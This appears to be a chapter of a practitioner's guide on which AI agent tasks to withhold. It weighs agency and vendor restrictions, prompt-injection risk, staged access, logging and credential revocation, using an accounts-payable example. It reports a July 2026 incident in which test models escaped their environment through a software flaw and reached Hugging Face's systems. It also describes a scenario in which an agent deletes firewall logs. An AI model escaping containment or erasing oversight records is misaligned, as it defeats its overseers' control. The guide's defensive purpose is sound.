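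If one fraud could bankrupt the company, even a good result would not satisfy its limit of a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of ruin. With a miss rate of 20%, the chance of at least one fraud in a year is still 18%. To meet the limit, the clerk could miss no more than about one harmful request in 1,000, and the company would need about 3,000 test requests without a miss to show this. Limiting how much money the clerk and the assistant can release together would be more realistic.

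## Which tasks are withheld in practice, and when to reopen the decision

Security agencies, developers and advisers have published restrictions on what agents may do, which a company can compare with its own. Some of these restrictions have changed within a year, so the company also needs to know when to reconsider its decisions.

### What the security agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains the broadest restriction, limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the document on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies also ask organisations to consider simpler solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value. The accounts-payable company followed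 similar advice when it used ordinary code to match and pay invoices.

The agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They do not say how an organisation would know when that has happened.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used softer wording in a notice on 24 July. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, which makes low-risk tasks a starting point instead of a limit. It also referred readers to the May guidance, so it has not withdrawn the stricter rule.

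CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written with eight other agencies, covers computers that control physical equipment in places such as dams and water treatment plants. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, meaning decisions about physical safety, because the models are unreliable and may give operators false information. They list prompt injection as a separate risk, so this restriction would still make sense if someone solved that risk.

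The agencies accept language models elsewhere in the same organisations, typically in business systems that work on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant's network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. A hijacked model could then give bad maintenance advice but could not open a valve.

### What developers block in their own products

Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude operate websites for a user. When the pilot began in August 2025, Anthropic blocked the extension from financial, adult and piracy sites, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Claude could make purchases if the user confirmed them, according to Anthropic's announcement.

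Anthropic has since relaxed one of these rules and tightened another. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude can now visit financial sites with the user's permission, but still not adult or piracy sites. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, financial trades, new accounts and permanent deletions, even with permission. Claude can therefore look at a bank's website but not make a payment there. Anthropic does not explain the changes on either page, but they are consistent with judging each action separately instead of approving or rejecting a whole service.

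Anthropic's help pages also contradict each other. The troubleshooting page still lists banks and investment platforms among the sites blocked by default. The safety page prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data, while the permissions guide allows it with explicit permission. A company that relies on a vendor's restriction should test it with an account where a failure would do no harm.

The company should also ask how the vendor enforces each rule. Software can block a website by its address without understanding the page. The permissions guide prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in emails or web content, but enforcing this requires recognising such instructions, which is the unsolved problem. The company should therefore not count that rule as an independent boundary.

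Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process health information or open work accounts with sensitive company data. Running the original accounts-payable assistant in the extension would have gone against this advice. The extension is off by default for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even if an administrator turns it on, the extension cannot open any site until they allow specific sites or change the default policy.

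OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional, stricter setting for users at higher risk of being targeted. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The setting disables certain tools deterministically, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains, so an attacker cannot manipulate the model into using them.

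According to Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, Lockdown Mode disables features including Agent Mode and Deep Research, and limits browsing to cached copies of pages. A request for a live page could carry stolen data to an attacker's server, and using a cached copy avoids that request. Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent data theft, so a false statement on a cached page could still mislead the user.

OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding tool Codex. The labels warn users, who can still choose to use the features. Google's Chrome agent has some fixed rules, including the limit on web addresses written by the model.

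### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block all AI browsers. Its reasons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, include indirect prompt injection, but also agents that make wrong purchases through faulty reasoning and employees who let the browser complete their security training.

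Gartner's report is titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, but Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm as saying that security chiefs must block these browsers "in the foreseeable future". That phrase and "for now" suggest rather different waiting times.

| Task | Who withholds it or advises doing so | Reason given | Condition for lifting the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensitive or higher-risk task for an agent | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Agents may behave unexpectedly, and security practices are immature | Practices, evaluations and standards mature |
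| Safety decisions in industrial control systems | CISA and partners | Models are unreliable and make things up | None stated |
| Visiting adult and piracy sites | Anthropic | The sites are high-risk | None stated |
| Purchases, trades, new accounts and permanent deletions in the browser | Anthropic | To protect the user | None stated; the user cannot override the ban |
| Live browsing and agent features in Lockdown Mode | OpenAI, for users who choose the setting | Prompt injection could expose private data | The user turns the setting off |
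| All use of AI browsers at work | Gartner, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Prompt injection, mistaken actions and stolen credentials | Companies can manage the risks adequately |

None of these conditions includes a test that a company could run, so a company that adopts one of the restrictions should write its own condition, based on the reason for that restriction. For example, evidence that a model resists prompt injection would not justify letting it make safety decisions in a chemical plant, because the agencies' objection is that models make mistakes.

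### Low-risk tasks or enforced boundaries

To apply the agencies' rule that agents should be kept to low-risk tasks, a manager doesn't need to estimate an attack success rate but does have to decide what "low-risk" means. A strict reading would bar uses that are already common. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the rule strictly.

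OpenAI's enterprise guide allows agents to do consequential work if controls outside the model limit the effects. It recommends placing each control close to the effect, for example by having the payment system enforce the payment limit. It also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less governed alternatives. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells agents, but the concern is reasonable. An employee who cannot use an approved tool may paste invoices into a personal account, where the company has no log.

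The agencies' rule works if people can recognise low-risk tasks in advance and those tasks stay low-risk. In the procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent, so its risk assessment went out of date. The rule also assumes that the organisation can do without agents for all other tasks, or that a simpler solution exists.

OpenAI's approach works if the boundaries cover every route to a harmful effect and hold when an agent tries to get past them. An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that they do. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The models escaped the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers.

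The incident did not involve prompt injection, and an invoice-reading model without tools has far less opportunity to escape. But the incident shows that a capable agent may find a way past a boundary that its owner considered secure. Withholding a tool is therefore safer than providing it and relying on other software to contain the agent.

The two positions differ less if a company calls a task low-risk when an attacker with full control of the model could not cause more harm than the company's limits allow. An enforced boundary can then make a task low-risk, so the redesigned payment system could qualify, while the original assistant would not.

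The agencies and OpenAI still differ over sensitive data. The agencies would keep an agent away from customer files, while OpenAI would allow access if the company using the agent controls where the data can go. The agencies' caution makes more sense when the company cannot be sure it has found every route by which data could leave. In EchoLeak, the data could leave by a route that a reviewer of Copilot's tools would have missed.

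### Widening access one step at a time

Both the agencies and OpenAI recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as evidence accumulates. Before each expansion, OpenAI advises documenting credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which actions need approval. The company deploying the agent should also check that its monitoring and recovery plans still work with the wider access.

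Adding capabilities one at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. The company should also repeat the whole screen after each addition, because a new tool, such as email, could complete the lethal trifecta.

As with the risk limit, the company should set its evidence requirements before it sees any results. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, an organisation considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator requires warnings 30 days in advance, a 25% reduction in downtime and a 15% reduction in maintenance costs, with few false alarms. A system could meet all these targets and still be easy to manipulate, so a company whose model reads outsiders' text should also set targets for resistance to attack.

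The accounts-payable company could introduce its redesigned system in four stages. The figures are invented.

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 1,000 past invoices without paying any | The model extracts all three fields correctly from 99% of them, and no error would have caused a wrong payment |
| 2 | Read new invoices and propose payments for a clerk to release | Three months pass without a wrong match, and planted attacks never change the receiving account |
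| 3 | Pay matched invoices of up to £2,000 each and £20,000 a day in total | Three more months pass without an unexplained payment, and staff can shut the system down within 15 minutes in a drill |
| 4 | Pay all matched invoices within the bank's £250,000 daily cap | The company reviews this permission every six months |

The planted attacks are essential because a period without a successful attack is weak evidence of safety. At 50 hostile attempts a year, a system would face only about 12 in three months. Even if all of them failed, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 22%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

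OpenAI prefers expiring permissions to permanent ones. If nobody renews the stage 4 permission after six months, the system should return to stage 3. This way, someone has to make a case for keeping the wider access, and the system becomes safer if people forget the review.

### Why a better benchmark score may not be enough

Suppose a task has been withheld because one successful attack could ruin the company. A new model with a lower attack success rate makes ruin less likely but does not reduce the loss from a successful attack. Even if the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.02%, the yearly chance of a successful attack would still be far above the directors' limit. It would be very hard to show by testing that a rate met that limit, so it is more practical to lift this kind of restriction when the possible loss falls, for example because a payment system now enforces a lower cap.

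If a company restricted a task because smaller losses were too frequent, a better test score can justify lifting the restriction. The company should first confirm the improvement on its own system and recalculate the expected loss. Anthropic moved Claude in Chrome from a research preview to a wider beta partly because of better test results. With Opus 4.5, the new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 7.6% to 1.4%, though Anthropic said that a rate of 1% was still a "meaningful risk".

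Wider access can cancel out such an improvement. When the attack success rate falls from 7.6% to 1.4%, each attempt is about five times less likely to succeed. But if more users bring ten times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks still roughly doubles.

### What should trigger a review

A company should reopen its decision after any change that could alter what the agent reads, what it can do or how well its controls work:

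- A new model: The company repeats its attack tests and checks that the model still does the ordinary work correctly.
- A new tool or data source: The company adds it to the inventory and repeats the screen for dangerous combinations.
- A connector update: The owner reviews any new action or destination before the agent can use it.
- A change in the vendor's settings: The company checks whether a control it relied on still exists.
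- An incident or a newly published attack: The company tests whether the same method works on its own system, even if the incident happened elsewhere.

Changes to a vendor's settings are easy to overlook because the organisation may not have changed anything itself. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, a user in manual mode approves a plan that lists the websites Claude will visit. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, the newer panel does not present a plan, and by default Claude screens its own actions and asks the user only when needed. An organisation that allowed the extension because its staff approved every plan would need to reconsider that decision.

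The company also needs fixed review dates because some changes happen gradually, such as other agents starting to rely on an agent's output. At each review, the company can tighten restrictions as well as relax them.

A decision to reduce access has no effect if the software keeps using old permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that relies on authorisation decisions saved when it started. An attacker who compromises its scheduling software can use account functions that should require a new check for every request. The system should check permissions each time it uses a tool, so a change takes effect immediately.

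### What to log

The company needs records that show what the agent attempted and what actually happened. Based on OpenAI's minimum list, the accounts-payable system should record the following for each invoice:

- the person or event that started the task, and the staff member responsible for the system
- the identity of the agent and the versions of its model and software
- a reference to the invoice and the payment rules in force
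- the proposed payment and the receiving account
- the result of each check, including refusals and approvals
- the amount that left the bank, if any

Records of refusals give early warning of an attack. They also help the company replace its guess of 50 hostile attempts a year with a count, although the count will omit undetected attacks.

Investigators may need the full text of an attack, but storing every email creates a collection of private information. OpenAI advises against indiscriminate collection, while David C suggests that organisations may need to store all of a model's inputs and outputs. The company can keep ordinary logs short and store the full text for a limited time in a separate place that only investigators can access.

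An agent should not be able to alter its own logs. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and deletes the evidence. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

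### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

OpenAI treats stopping an agent's current work as a separate operation from revoking its credentials, the passwords or tokens that other systems accept as proof of its permission. It separates them because stopping the work can leave the credentials valid, and revoking the credentials can leave the agent running.

Suppose staff discover at 10 a.m. that instructions in an invoice were used to hijack the original accounts-payable assistant. They end its session, so it makes no more requests. But it has already passed the purchasing agent a payment token that works until 6 p.m. The purchasing agent, or an attacker who has stolen the token from it, can keep making payments for eight hours.

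If staff only revoke the token, the payment system may still process 30 payments it accepted earlier. They need to stop the assistant, revoke the token and cancel the waiting payments. They must then check for changes that would outlast the session, such as new bank details or false notes in the assistant's memory. Tokens that expire after a few minutes reduce the damage if someone forgets a step.

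OpenAI recommends that companies decide in advance who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what must happen before it resumes work. It also recommends practising this response before giving an agent broad autonomy. It would let agents carry out containment steps that people have already approved, but leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

The company also needs another way to do the work while the agent is off. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills needed to run equipment manually. They recommend setting thresholds at which operators return to a system without AI. Clerks at the accounts-payable company could process a few invoices by hand each week so they can take over during an incident.

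### The decision on the accounts-payable assistant

The company allows the redesigned system to read invoices, draft replies and pay matched invoices. It does not let a model change bank details.

| Task | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and extract three fields | Allow | The model gains tools, memory or access to the ledger |
| Draft replies to suppliers | Allow, but staff check and send them | Staff stop reading the drafts, or the model can see other suppliers' records |
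| Pay invoices that match an order, within the bank's cap | Allow | Orders or bank details no longer come from a trusted source, or one payment could ruin the company |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Withhold | The company can verify new details independently and limit the loss from a false change |

Drafting needs a separate model because the one that reads invoices has no access to company records. Software gives the drafting model one email and the records of the supplier who sent it. If the company cannot confirm the sender, the model gets no records. The program that displays the drafts must not load outside images or links, because loading them could leak data before a clerk reads the draft. The company could later automate some replies by letting the model choose from fixed messages, such as a confirmation that an invoice has arrived.

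If the purchasing agent began issuing orders without a staff check, the company could no longer trust the matches, and clerks would have to go back to releasing the payments themselves. Two people should have to approve any order large enough to threaten the company's survival, whether or not a model has read the invoice.

Letting a model change bank details would save the company very little compared with the risk. A clerk paid £25 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of 40 changes a year, costs about £170 a year. If a successful attack costs £400,000 and there are 50 attempts a year, using the model saves money only if fewer than about one attempt in 120,000 (0.0008%) succeeds.

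The company could reduce the loss by limiting payments to a new account to £2,000 until the supplier confirms, via a phone number already on file, that the money has arrived. The break-even rate would then rise to about 0.17%, still slightly below the optimistic estimate of 0.2%. If suppliers could instead submit new details through a secure website and the bank could confirm who owned the account, ordinary code could make the change without a model.
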